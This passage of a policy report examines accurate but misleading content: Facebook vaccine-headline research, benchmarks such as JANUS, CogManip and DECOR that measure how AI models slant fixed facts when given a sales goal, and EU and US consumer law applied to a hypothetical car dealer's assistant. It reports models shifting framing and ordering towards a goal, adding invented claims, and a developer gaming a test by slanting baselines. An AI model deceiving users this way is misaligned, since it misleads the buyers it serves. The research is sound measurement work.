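AI may ease the shortage of note writers. Mündges cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. A model could easily draft a note with both fire rates for each of the campaign's 24,000 posts, but contributors would still have to rate the notes.

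In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It is not yet publishing notes there, and fact-checking continues for now. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Board objected that notes are not an adequate replacement and often rely on fact-checkers' work. The "missing context" rating remains in use in other countries outside the United States.

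### What the Facebook vaccine data show

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand provide the best field evidence on accurate but misleading posts in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, which *Science* published in 2024. They estimate how much different kinds of COVID-19 vaccine stories reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. Facebook was still using fact-checkers in the United States at the time.

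VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes research that began with two experiments on 18,725 people. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked, and rated their willingness to take a vaccine before and after. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a lot from item to item, and being false was not enough to make an item persuasive.

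The second experiment used 90 widely shared vaccine articles and 10,122 people. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggested health effect consistently predicted how a headline changed vaccination intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more on average, but once the researchers accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine seem, falsity no longer had a significant effect. A mainstream source did not make a significant difference either.

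Allen, Watts and Rand then used crowdsourced ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January and March 2021. They combined these predictions with Facebook's data on how often its roughly 233 million American users saw each link.

The links drew 2.7 billion views. Those that fact-checkers had flagged as false, out of context or a mixture received 8.7 million, or 0.3 percent. According to estimates in Iyer (2024), *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, flagged misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by just over 2 points, 46 times as much.

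### Why the unflagged stories had more effect

Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but very few people saw them. A rough calculation reproduces the smaller estimate. Dividing 8.7 million views by 233 million users gives about 0.037 views each, and if each view lowered intentions by the 1.5 points from the first experiment, the average loss would be

0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.056 points,

which is close to the published 0.05. For unflagged stories to have 46 times the effect with the same persuasive power per view, they would need about 400 million views (46 × 8.7 million). At half the persuasive power, they would need 800 million. Both figures are consistent with the "hundreds of millions" of views that ScienceAlert reported for these stories.

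One *Chicago Tribune* story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline reported that "a 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was looking into the cause. According to Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, the story reached more than 20 percent of Facebook's American users. Even if each view lowered intentions to get vaccinated only a fifth as much as a view of a flagged link, the story would have lowered them more than all the flagged links combined.

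### How reliable the estimate is

Shortly after people saw one headline, the experiments measured what they said they intended to do, not whether they got vaccinated. A population estimate also depends on how long the effect lasts and whether a fifth alarming headline moves people as much as the first, and these experiments could not show either.

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content, but MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes that analysis as exploratory. The researchers estimated that vaccination intentions fell by 2.3 percentage points in total, or about 5.4 million of the 233 million users. The 3 million figure therefore implies that a little over half of the drop in intentions translated into missed vaccinations.

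The unflagged category also includes stories that fact-checkers never examined, so Walsh goes too far in describing the sceptical stories as "not false". Links from low-credibility sites drew 5.1 percent of all views, or about 138 million, and some of those stories were probably false. Those stories are unlikely to overturn the main result, because VaccineNation reports that almost all of the estimated effect came from mainstream sites. But the 46-fold figure compares flagged with unflagged content, and the ratio for false against accurate content could be quite different.

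Facebook's rules may have increased the ratio. Facebook announced a ban on false COVID-19 vaccine claims in December 2020 and extended it to vaccines in general in February 2021 (Broniatowski et al., 2023). It was also reducing the reach of posts that fact-checkers had flagged. False stories may have had few views partly because these measures worked, so the ratio is a poor argument for dropping them.

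The data also cover only links, not photos, text posts or videos uploaded directly to Facebook. Including these would raise the total effect, but could widen or narrow the 46-fold gap. The gap would shrink if false claims spread more through memes and videos than through news links.

Despite these problems, the finding that accurate or at least unflagged stories mattered more seems likely to hold. The gap is so large that unflagged stories would still have mattered much more even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

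### Would a rule have caught the news as well?

Summaries of the study describe the *Tribune* story differently. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) calls it true, while AAAS's *Studied on social media*, from the publisher of *Science*, says the headline's framing "falsely implied causation". Both descriptions are defensible. The doctor had died, the CDC was investigating, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. But many people on Facebook read only the headline, and a headline about a death soon after a vaccination suggests that the vaccine caused it.

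The missing fact is again a rate, this time the ordinary death rate. Just under one in a hundred Americans dies in a typical year, so among a million Americans chosen at random, more than 300 would die within any two weeks, whether or not they had been vaccinated. Far fewer healthy people of working age would die, but some would. Once millions of people have been vaccinated, deaths like this one are bound to occur by coincidence.

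That does not make the report paltering, because nothing in accounts of the study suggests the newspaper meant to mislead anyone. The possible link was also a legitimate question while the investigation was open.

If Facebook had used the researchers' model to demote the stories most likely to lower vaccination intentions, it would have been applying a causal-predictive rule in Klass's sense, and it would have demoted the *Tribune* story. But the model predicts a story's effect on intentions, and a justified warning can lower them too. In April 2021, American health officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of rare blood clots. Accurate reports of the pause implied, correctly, that the vaccine could harm some people. A platform that demoted those reports would have shown important safety news to fewer people and given editors a reason to delay the next such story.

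A "missing context" label would have done less damage, because it mostly preserves a story's reach among followers. But it would still have stopped Facebook from recommending the article, which harms a newspaper. Fact-checkers would have struggled to justify the label, since nobody could show during the investigation that the implied claim was false. A note giving the background death rate would have avoided both problems. The study did not test whether such a note would have changed many readers' minds.

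Another example from Penn Engineering would be easier to regulate. Allen says the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The headline omitted that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. That fact was known and short enough to fit in the headline, so a rule against misleading omission could require it without anyone having to settle an open scientific question.

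Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely to give readers a false impression, as well as whether it is false. Allen suggests that platforms review the accounts with the most followers first, and favours crowdsourced moderation such as Community Notes. Reviewing the largest accounts first makes sense because views were so concentrated, but it would put established newspapers under the closest scrutiny.

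### What carries over to AI

Allen, Watts and Rand studied content from early 2021, before ChatGPT's public release, and did not compare human authors with AI ones. But their second experiment suggests that what a headline implies about harm matters more than whether it is false or who published it. An AI-written post that implied the same danger using only accurate facts could therefore be persuasive, which fits the results of Costello and colleagues' truth-constrained conversations.

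The *Tribune* story's reach would be harder to reproduce. The story had a large effect because tens of millions of people saw it, and AI makes posts easy to produce but doesn't bring them readers. To match the story's 54.9 million views, the campaign's 24,000 posts about car fires would need to average almost 2,300 views each. New accounts with few followers would struggle to get that many unless Facebook's algorithm recommended their posts.

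A campaign could use its accounts to promote real news stories that already suit its purpose, which would be easier than writing something misleading. A misinformation rule strict enough to catch those stories would also penalise the newspapers that published them. Platforms can instead act against the accounts under separate rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which apply whether or not the posts are true.

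## Tests of how AI models slant a fixed set of facts

To stop the dealer's assistant from slanting its answers, a regulator would need a way to measure slant. Most existing tests of deceptive AI are designed to catch falsehoods. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. All 50 test whether models make things up, and nine test for omission. Three touch on true statements that mislead, but none makes them its main subject. Shi and colleagues point out that misleading true statements are harder to test for, because someone has to specify what the model should have said or judge what a reader would infer.

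In some newer tests, a model still fails only if it makes a false claim. Under the scoring rules in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the judge must not count it as a false claim when a company's AI agent leaves out the remedy the company owes, so the dealer's assistant would pass a test like that.

*JANUS*, published in June 2026 and revised in October, keeps the facts fixed and measures whether giving a model a goal changes how it presents them. The test is good enough to compare models or to check whether a new instruction makes a model's answers more slanted, but it can't show that a particular answer misled anyone.

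### How JANUS works

The benchmark has 160 invented scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario has six facts about a product, policy or other option, three favourable and three adverse. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts and the researchers revised them.

The model under test summarises the same six facts twice for someone who is about to make a decision. One prompt is just a request for a summary. The other gives the model a role and an institutional goal, such as being an enrolment specialist for a health plan that is trying to sign up more families. The goal prompt contains no instruction to deceive, and both prompts present the facts in the same order.

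A small AI model, Qwen3-8B, then works out which sentences express which facts. The researchers compare the two summaries on five measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | Whether the summary includes more of the favourable facts than of the adverse ones |
| Emphasis | How much of the text goes to each side |
| Ordering | How often a favourable fact comes before an adverse one |
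| Specificity | Whether exact figures give way to vague wording |
| Framing | Whether the wording helps the goal more than a neutral statement of the same fact would |

Qwen3-8B also scores the framing of each sentence as 1 if the wording helps the goal, −1 if it hurts the goal and 0 if it does neither. The result for each measure is the goal-driven summary's score minus the neutral summary's.

Selection is the difference between two shares:

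selection = (favourable facts included / 3) − (adverse facts included / 3)

Emphasis depends on tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A simple way to calculate it is

emphasis = (favourable tokens − adverse tokens) / (favourable tokens + adverse tokens)

where "favourable tokens" are those in sentences about favourable facts. On both formulas, 0 means balance and 1 means that only the favourable side appears.

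### Scoring the dealer's assistant

Suppose the dealer's assistant has six facts about the petrol car. Three help to sell it: 12 electric cars caught fire last year, the petrol car is cheaper to buy, and it refuels in five minutes. Three count against it: 300 petrol cars caught fire, petrol cars catch fire three times as often as electric ones, and petrol costs more per mile than electricity. With invented token counts, three possible answers would score as follows:

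| Answer | Favourable facts | Adverse facts | Favourable tokens | Adverse tokens | Selection | Emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral summary | 3 | 3 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 12 fires | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All six facts, with the 12 fires in detail | 3 | 3 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the last answer, selection is 3/3 − 3/3 = 0 and emphasis is (150 − 50) / 200 = 0.5. The neutral summary scores 0 on both measures, so these scores are also the changes from neutral. A regulator who only checked for missing facts would pass the last answer, even though three quarters of it promotes the petrol car.

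### What the models did

The researchers tested 12 configurations of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Giving them a goal hardly affected selection, which changed by −0.004 to 0.031. Framing moved towards the goal in all 12, by about 0.15 to 0.30. Favourable facts also came earlier in all 12, a statistically significant change in 11. Emphasis changed significantly in seven.

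These shifts are real but fairly modest. The average framing shift was 0.20, equivalent to one sentence in five moving one step towards the goal. The average ordering shift was 0.106. Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs, so this is about one pair changing places.

One scenario involved a health plan with an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900. The neutral summary stated the figure without comment. The goal-driven summary called it "just $8,900" and described the plan's refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net". It also added that this restriction kept premiums low, which was not among the six facts. The benchmark was designed to isolate accurate but misleading answers, but some answers also contain invented claims, and the framing score doesn't distinguish these from misleading presentation of the facts.

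Slant was strongest in the media, workplace and finance scenarios, and close to zero for most models in the legal ones. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned first were consistently more neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini shifted least. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products.

### What a duty to include every material fact would miss

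The models included all six facts in 92.9 percent of the summaries they wrote with a goal, compared with 96.8 percent of those they wrote without one. Where both summaries included all six facts, favourable facts still came earlier under a goal in all 12 configurations, significantly so in 11. A duty to include every material fact would therefore have caught only about 7 percent of the goal-driven summaries and missed most of the slant that JANUS found.

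It would still be worth having. The JANUS prompts supply only six facts, which a model can easily fit into a summary. A real assistant chooses from hundreds, and the dealer could tell it never to mention petrol fires. Leaving out a fact probably also does more harm than describing it favourably, because a buyer who finds the fire rates in the last line can at least use them. Even in this easy test, the share of adverse facts that Llama 3.1 8B included fell from 99.2 to 95.8 percent when it had a goal, which suggests some selective omission.

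A better instruction may reduce the rest of the slant. The researchers told two of the smaller models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, while keeping the goal in the prompt. This cut the framing shift by nearly two thirds in both models.

### How far to trust the scores

The researchers checked 100 of Qwen3-8B's framing scores by hand and agreed with 79, for a kappa of 0.685. This agreement is well above what human labellers reached on misleading statements in Jones and colleagues' study, probably because comparing one sentence with one known fact is easier.

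The size of the measured shift depends heavily on which model is the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen3-8B as judge, the framing shift rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for one model and from 0.234 to 0.315 for another. The slant was in the same direction with both judges, but under a regulatory limit of 0.25, both models would have passed with Qwen3-8B as judge and failed with Llama 3.1 70B.

The October revision adds a check by two human annotators. They compared 50 pairs of summaries, the 25 with the highest JANUS scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. For each pair, they said which summary, if either, gave a more favourable impression than the full evidence warranted. They picked the goal-driven summary in 56 percent of judgements on the high-scoring pairs and in 14 percent of those on the low-scoring pairs.

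So the scores do track something people recognise as misleading. But in 44 percent of judgements on the most slanted pairs, the annotators did not pick the goal-driven summary, so a high score is weak evidence that any particular answer is misleading. The annotators could also see all six facts, so their judgements can't show what someone who read only the summary would have believed or decided.

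Smith and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, and recorded how far their beliefs moved towards it. Beliefs moved 78 percent less when the interface pointed out the model's manipulative tactics. But the model was allowed to make false claims, so the experiment doesn't fill the gap in JANUS.

### Neutral compared with what?

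JANUS uses each model's own neutral summary as the baseline, so nobody has to write a perfectly balanced summary for every scenario. But a model that slants equally in both conditions scores zero. If the dealer's assistant gave the last answer in the table above even when asked for a neutral summary, its change in emphasis would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A developer who knew that a regulator relied on this test could train a model to slant its neutral summaries in this way.

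The baseline can also lean the other way. In the health-plan scenario, the neutral summary ended with a warning that the plan's terms made costs "unpredictable", which goes further than the six facts and makes the goal-driven summary look more slanted by comparison. Besides the goal, the prompts differed in that only the neutral one included an instruction to use nothing but the facts provided. When the researchers deleted that instruction and reran two models, the ordering shift was about a quarter smaller in one and a third smaller in the other, though the framing results barely changed.

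An alternative is to compare a model's answer with two deliberately one-sided ones. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) measures whether a model's supposedly neutral headlines about failed UN Security Council resolutions are closer to headlines supporting a country or to headlines opposing it. But the midpoint between two slanted answers isn't necessarily fair. The midpoint between "electric cars are safer" and "petrol cars are safer" is "they are about equally safe", which the fire rates contradict.

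*BiasLab* (2026), a test of bias in AI models, counts a preference as bias only when an external standard exists for judging it. The law provides one for gender and age, but most topics have none. A regulator could therefore defend a slant test much more easily for advice on car safety, where the fire rates serve as the standard, than for political advice.

Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, uses existing articles as the baseline instead of a model's own idea of neutrality. An AI model rewrote 60 news articles in slanted ways without changing their facts, and kept a record of every edit. Three other models then tried to detect and undo the slant, but reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the edits. This figure slightly understates their ability, since they never saw the originals and there can be more than one fair way to order an article.

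The false alarms matter more for enforcement. The three models flagged between 17 and 75 percent of the unedited articles as slanted. Some of those articles may have been slanted, but a regulator could hardly act on a detector that flags so much ordinary news. The judge in JANUS has an easier task because it is given the original fact and the goal, both of which a regulator would have to find in a real case.

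### Longer conversations and campaigns

JANUS scores one answer at a time, but a car buyer might ask the assistant a dozen questions. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, each a four-turn conversation. GPT-4o both played the user and scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Fabrication averaged less than 1 and obfuscation between 2 and 3, which suggests that models obscure facts more often than they invent them.

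CogManip doesn't restrict models to true claims, however, and its total score combines fabrication with subtler tactics. GPT-4o may also be easier or harder to manipulate than a person. An earlier test, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), scores paltering as a separate category, but it also uses an AI judge.

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no neutral answer. It splits the source material into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by importance. An AI model then scores how far the response omits, distorts, dodges or obscures each fact. The researchers tested the method on 600 single responses that experts had labelled as deceptive or honest. Given one deceptive and one honest response, it would rank the deceptive one as worse about 94 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for asking GPT-4o whether a response was deceptive.

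On 47 longer conversations, the method was only 65 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It would probably do worse if every statement were true, because removing its check for invented or distorted facts reduced its accuracy more than removing any other check.

None of these methods would score the political campaign's 24,000 posts as a whole. The closest test is in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, where Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true posts into misleading sequences. Most of the AI models that read them accepted rumours that no post had established, though people may react differently.

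Misleading material seems to sway models less when they also get the missing context. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave models either a true statement that didn't apply to the question or a false one that did, both pointing to the same wrong answer. Adding the relevant fact almost eliminated the effect of the true statement, but not of the false one. If people respond the same way, a note giving both fire rates would work better against the campaign's accurate posts than against false ones.

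## Consumer law on accurate but misleading messages

A regulator who caught the dealer's assistant mentioning only the 12 electric-car fires could act under existing consumer law, which no longer requires a false statement in either Europe or the United States. In *Donaldson v. Read Magazine* (1948), a case about puzzle contests, the US Supreme Court observed that an advertisement can be completely misleading as a whole although "every sentence separately considered is literally true". European rules have covered deceptive presentation since a 1984 directive on misleading advertising.

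### What the EU directive prohibits

The main European law is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 6(1), a commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer "in any way, including overall presentation". The second part applies "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's price, benefits or risks. It must also be likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken.

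The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the court considers an average member of that group instead. Under the directive's preamble, judges decide for themselves how such a person would typically react rather than applying a statistical test, so a case does not require a survey or an experiment. This keeps the cost of cases down, but judges may disagree about what misleads people, as the two researchers who labelled Jones and colleagues' transcripts often did.

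A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right. Deciding not to buy also counts. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) was an Italian case about a discounted laptop that a shopper could not find in stock. The EU Court of Justice held that "transactional decision" also covers closely related decisions, such as entering the shop. A misleading answer that brings someone to a car showroom could therefore break the rule even if they don't buy a car.

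Article 7 deals with misleading omissions. A trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or at the wrong time, counts as omitting it. Courts must allow for the medium's limits of space and time, which helps an advertiser with a small poster much more than a trader whose chatbot can write several paragraphs.

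Some unfair practices involve no deception. Article 5 prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence, the skill and care expected of an honest trader, and materially distort consumers' behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causes a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU AI Act later borrowed this test. Articles 8 and 9 prohibit aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair freedom of choice. One factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

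Authorities must be able to stop an unfair practice without proving that the trader was careless or meant to mislead. The dealer would therefore be responsible even if the assistant had learned the practice from past sales and nobody had decided to adopt it.

### When the correct information is there but hard to notice

The best-known European case on this point is *Teekanne* (2015), which the Court of Justice decided under food-labelling law rather than the 2005 directive. A German company sold a fruit tea called "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure", with pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers on the box. The tea contained no raspberry, vanilla or flavouring made from either. The ingredients list was correct, and a careful shopper could have worked out from it that they were missing.

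The Court held that a correct ingredient list does not always stop a package from being misleading. The words and pictures on a label must not suggest that an ingredient is present when only the list reveals that it is not. The Court left the final assessment to the German courts, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice later ruled against the company. So the car dealer could not safely rely on a full table of fire rates somewhere on its website if the assistant's answer gave buyers the wrong idea.

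In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), decided under the 2005 directive, a satellite television company had advertised subscriptions at 99 or 149 kroner a month and given less prominence to a compulsory charge of 389 kroner every six months. The charge added about 65 kroner a month, so the cheaper subscription cost about 164 kroner, roughly two thirds more than the highlighted price. The Court held that highlighting one part of a price and making an unavoidable part less conspicuous can be a misleading action if it gives consumers a mistaken impression of the total price and is likely to affect their decision. The directive can therefore apply to some of the slant that JANUS found in answers that left nothing out.

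### Framing and cognitive bias

Framing that creates no false belief is harder to challenge. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian lender offered customers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive because customers who saw the two offers together might think they could not have the loan without the insurance. The authority wanted the lender to leave seven days between the two signatures.

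The case concerned whether the average consumer is fully rational or has ordinary human weaknesses. IPPT's *CJEU* reports that the Court allowed judges to take cognitive biases into account, but held that a risk of bias does not necessarily amount to material distortion. Making the two offers together is not automatically aggressive or unfair, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Authorities that find a particular practice unfair may still require a cooling-off period if no equally effective measure would restrict the business less.

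*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) calls the Court's decision a cautious update. The decision requires it to be "duly established" that the practice distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) points out that "framing" normally refers to a type of cognitive bias, whereas the Court applied it to the lender's sales practice. The ruling is therefore only an indirect guide to a choice of wording such as "99.98 percent of electric cars did not catch fire". Tversky and Kahneman's results show that wording can change decisions a lot, but an authority would still need evidence about the specific wording under review.

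### The American tests

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC looks at the net impression of the whole message. It does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive or that anyone lost money.

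The 1983 statement treats half-truths differently from silence. A seller whose statement would mislead without a further fact must disclose that fact, but an omission isn't deceptive just because consumers would benefit from the information. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided that a tractor maker's failure to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank was unfair but not deceptive. The dealer's assistant is therefore more exposed to a deception claim once it has answered a question about fires than if it had never mentioned them.

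In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court applied the net-impression test to mailings that offered internet access. Free Press (2026) cited the ruling in its comments to the FTC on AI. The defendants sent about 4.4 million mailings, each containing a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back accurately disclosed that cashing the cheque meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee. About 225,000 people and small businesses were billed for the service, and fewer than 1 percent of them ever logged on.

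The court held that a mailing can mislead through its net impression even when it contains truthful disclosures. Few recipients used the internet service, which was good evidence that many had not realized they were buying it, because people who knowingly buy internet access usually try it. A regulator could look for similar evidence of what people understood from a conversation with an AI assistant, for example by asking recent car buyers which type of car they think catches fire more often.

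Competitors can sue over misleading advertising under a separate federal law, the Lanham Act. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim deceives people, but a competitor challenging a literally true claim must usually show with outside evidence, most often a consumer survey, that it misled a substantial part of the audience. Some courts relax this requirement when the advertiser set out to deceive.

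A 1992 case about antacids shows how a legal claim can fail at this stage. A commercial for Tums accurately told viewers that a rival product, Mylanta, contained aluminium and Tums did not. Mylanta's maker argued that viewers would conclude that aluminium was unsafe. It lost because the courts did not accept its survey as reliable proof that the commercial misled people. In a 2002 case about a night-time version of Mylanta, a survey showing that 15 percent of people were misled was enough proof.

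If a maker of electric cars sued the dealer, it could base its survey on a sample of the assistant's answers. But it would first have to obtain them, and private conversations may not count as the "commercial advertising or promotion" that the Act covers. In *Fashion Boutique v. Fendi* (2002), an appeals court held that 27 disparaging remarks by shop staff were too few to qualify in a market of thousands of customers. An assistant that gave the same slanted account to thousands of buyers would be easier to treat as advertising.

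### The dealer's assistant under the EU directive

The dealer is a trader, and an assistant that helps sell its cars is part of its commercial practice. The likely results depend on what the assistant does:

| Assistant's behaviour | Main provisions | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers a question about comparative risk with only the 12 electric-car fires | Articles 6(1) and 7(1) | Misleading |
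| Describes the 12 fires at length and gives both rates in the last line | Articles 6(1) and 7(2) | Depends on whether an average buyer would still get the wrong idea |
| Says that 99.98 percent of electric cars and 99.94 percent of petrol cars did not catch fire | Articles 5(2) and 6(1) | Probably lawful without evidence that the wording distorts decisions |
| Learns that a buyer lost a home to fire and keeps returning to garage fires | Articles 8 and 9 | Possibly aggressive |
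| Never mentions fires to a buyer who has not asked about them | Article 7(1) | Probably lawful |

The dealer's best defence in the first case is that the omitted fact would not have changed the buyer's decision. The difference in risk is only four fires a year per 10,000 cars, and a buyer might prefer the petrol car because it is cheaper. This defence is weak when the buyer has asked about fires and the assistant has used the subject to promote the petrol car. It would be stronger if the buyer asked in passing and spent the rest of the conversation on price.

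Both fire rates are probably material information in that conversation, even though the directive does not list them. The directive has a fixed list for invitations to purchase, including price and main characteristics, but otherwise what the consumer needs depends on the context. A court could therefore find the fire rates material here without requiring every car advertisement to state them.

### Messages written for one person

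In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for a period he had already paid for, and later charged him for service beyond that date. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice under the directive even though it affected only one person, and whether or not the company had acted deliberately. The information was false, but the Court's reasoning about the number of customers does not depend on that.

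The law is less clear about whose understanding counts. Suppose the assistant learns that a buyer is a parent with an unusual fear of fire, and chooses details that would mislead this buyer but might not mislead the average consumer. Article 5(3) protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. But they must belong to a clearly identifiable group, and the trader must reasonably be able to foresee the effect, so an anxious parent may not qualify.

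Courts can narrow this gap by considering how a reasonable person who had asked the same questions and received the same answers would have understood the exchange. Suppose the buyer writes, "So petrol is safer, then?" and the assistant replies that petrol cars are a very popular choice. The transcript shows what the buyer believes and that the assistant didn't correct the mistake, so a court would have little need to imagine how an average consumer would react.

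An objective standard also protects honest traders from liability for inferences that nobody could have predicted, so replacing it entirely with each buyer's own understanding would go too far. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a new definition of the average consumer. But the case for a completely different test is fairly weak for now, because personalisation added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Obtaining the transcripts is probably the bigger obstacle.

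### Enforcement so far

American regulators regularly challenge ordinary businesses for giving incomplete information. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm newsletter, reports that the FTC settled with a group of car dealerships that had allegedly advertised prices without mandatory fees. The FTC also warned 24 large healthcare companies that a price disclosure can be deceptive if it leaves out doctors' fees or covers only part of the expected treatment. Complying with a separate federal price transparency rule would not excuse them.

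Cases about AI have mostly concerned what companies claim about their products. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) discusses an FTC action over claims that a conversational AI tool could replace human customer-service staff. The case was an ordinary advertising dispute and did not depend on what the tool told customers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded the passenger compensation for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer was false, however, and no published decision yet seems to have penalised a company because its AI sales assistant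 misled someone with accurate facts.

### The "truthful outputs" order

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs". According to the order, Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination, could force models to produce false results. Colorado has since revised the law.

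The order gave the FTC 90 days, but the agency took about 200. It published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July after a 2–0 vote, and the comment period ended on 31 July. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version by early December.

The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers and pursue the user's objectives, so a company that secretly steers a system towards other objectives may deceive its customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that companies could avoid liability by prominently disclosing a model's aims, though a line "buried in terms of service" might not be enough. The FTC would not treat ordinary errors caused by technical limits as deceptive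 in themselves.

Although the proposal is mainly about ideology, its reasoning could apply to a general-purpose assistant that secretly favours one carmaker. It fits the dealer's assistant less well, because most people expect a dealer's software to promote the dealer's cars. The older net-impression test is more useful here, because a notice that "this assistant is designed to sell our cars" would reveal the motive but not the fact that petrol cars catch fire three times as often.

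The phrase "truthful outputs" is also a poor guide to what misleads people. If a state law required car-selling assistants to give both fire rates, it would change an answer in which every statement was true. But it would also make that answer less deceptive, so it is hard to see how the law could conflict with a federal ban on deception.

The State Attorneys General (2026) argue that the FTC's proposal wrongly implies that state and federal AI laws cannot coexist. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) supports telling consumers about unexpected objectives but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach. The disclosure theory rests on familiar law and will probably outlast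 the argument against state laws.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the 2005 directive and turn its rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions.

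EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the proposal as re-enacting the directive's substance, so the proposal should still cover accurate information that deceives. Article 10 would add a ban on online interfaces whose design or operation is likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers. Listing manipulation separately from deception could help with framing that creates no false belief. But it is uncertain whether courts would treat the content of a chatbot's answers as part of how a trader operates its interface, or apply the ban mainly to buttons, menus and screens.

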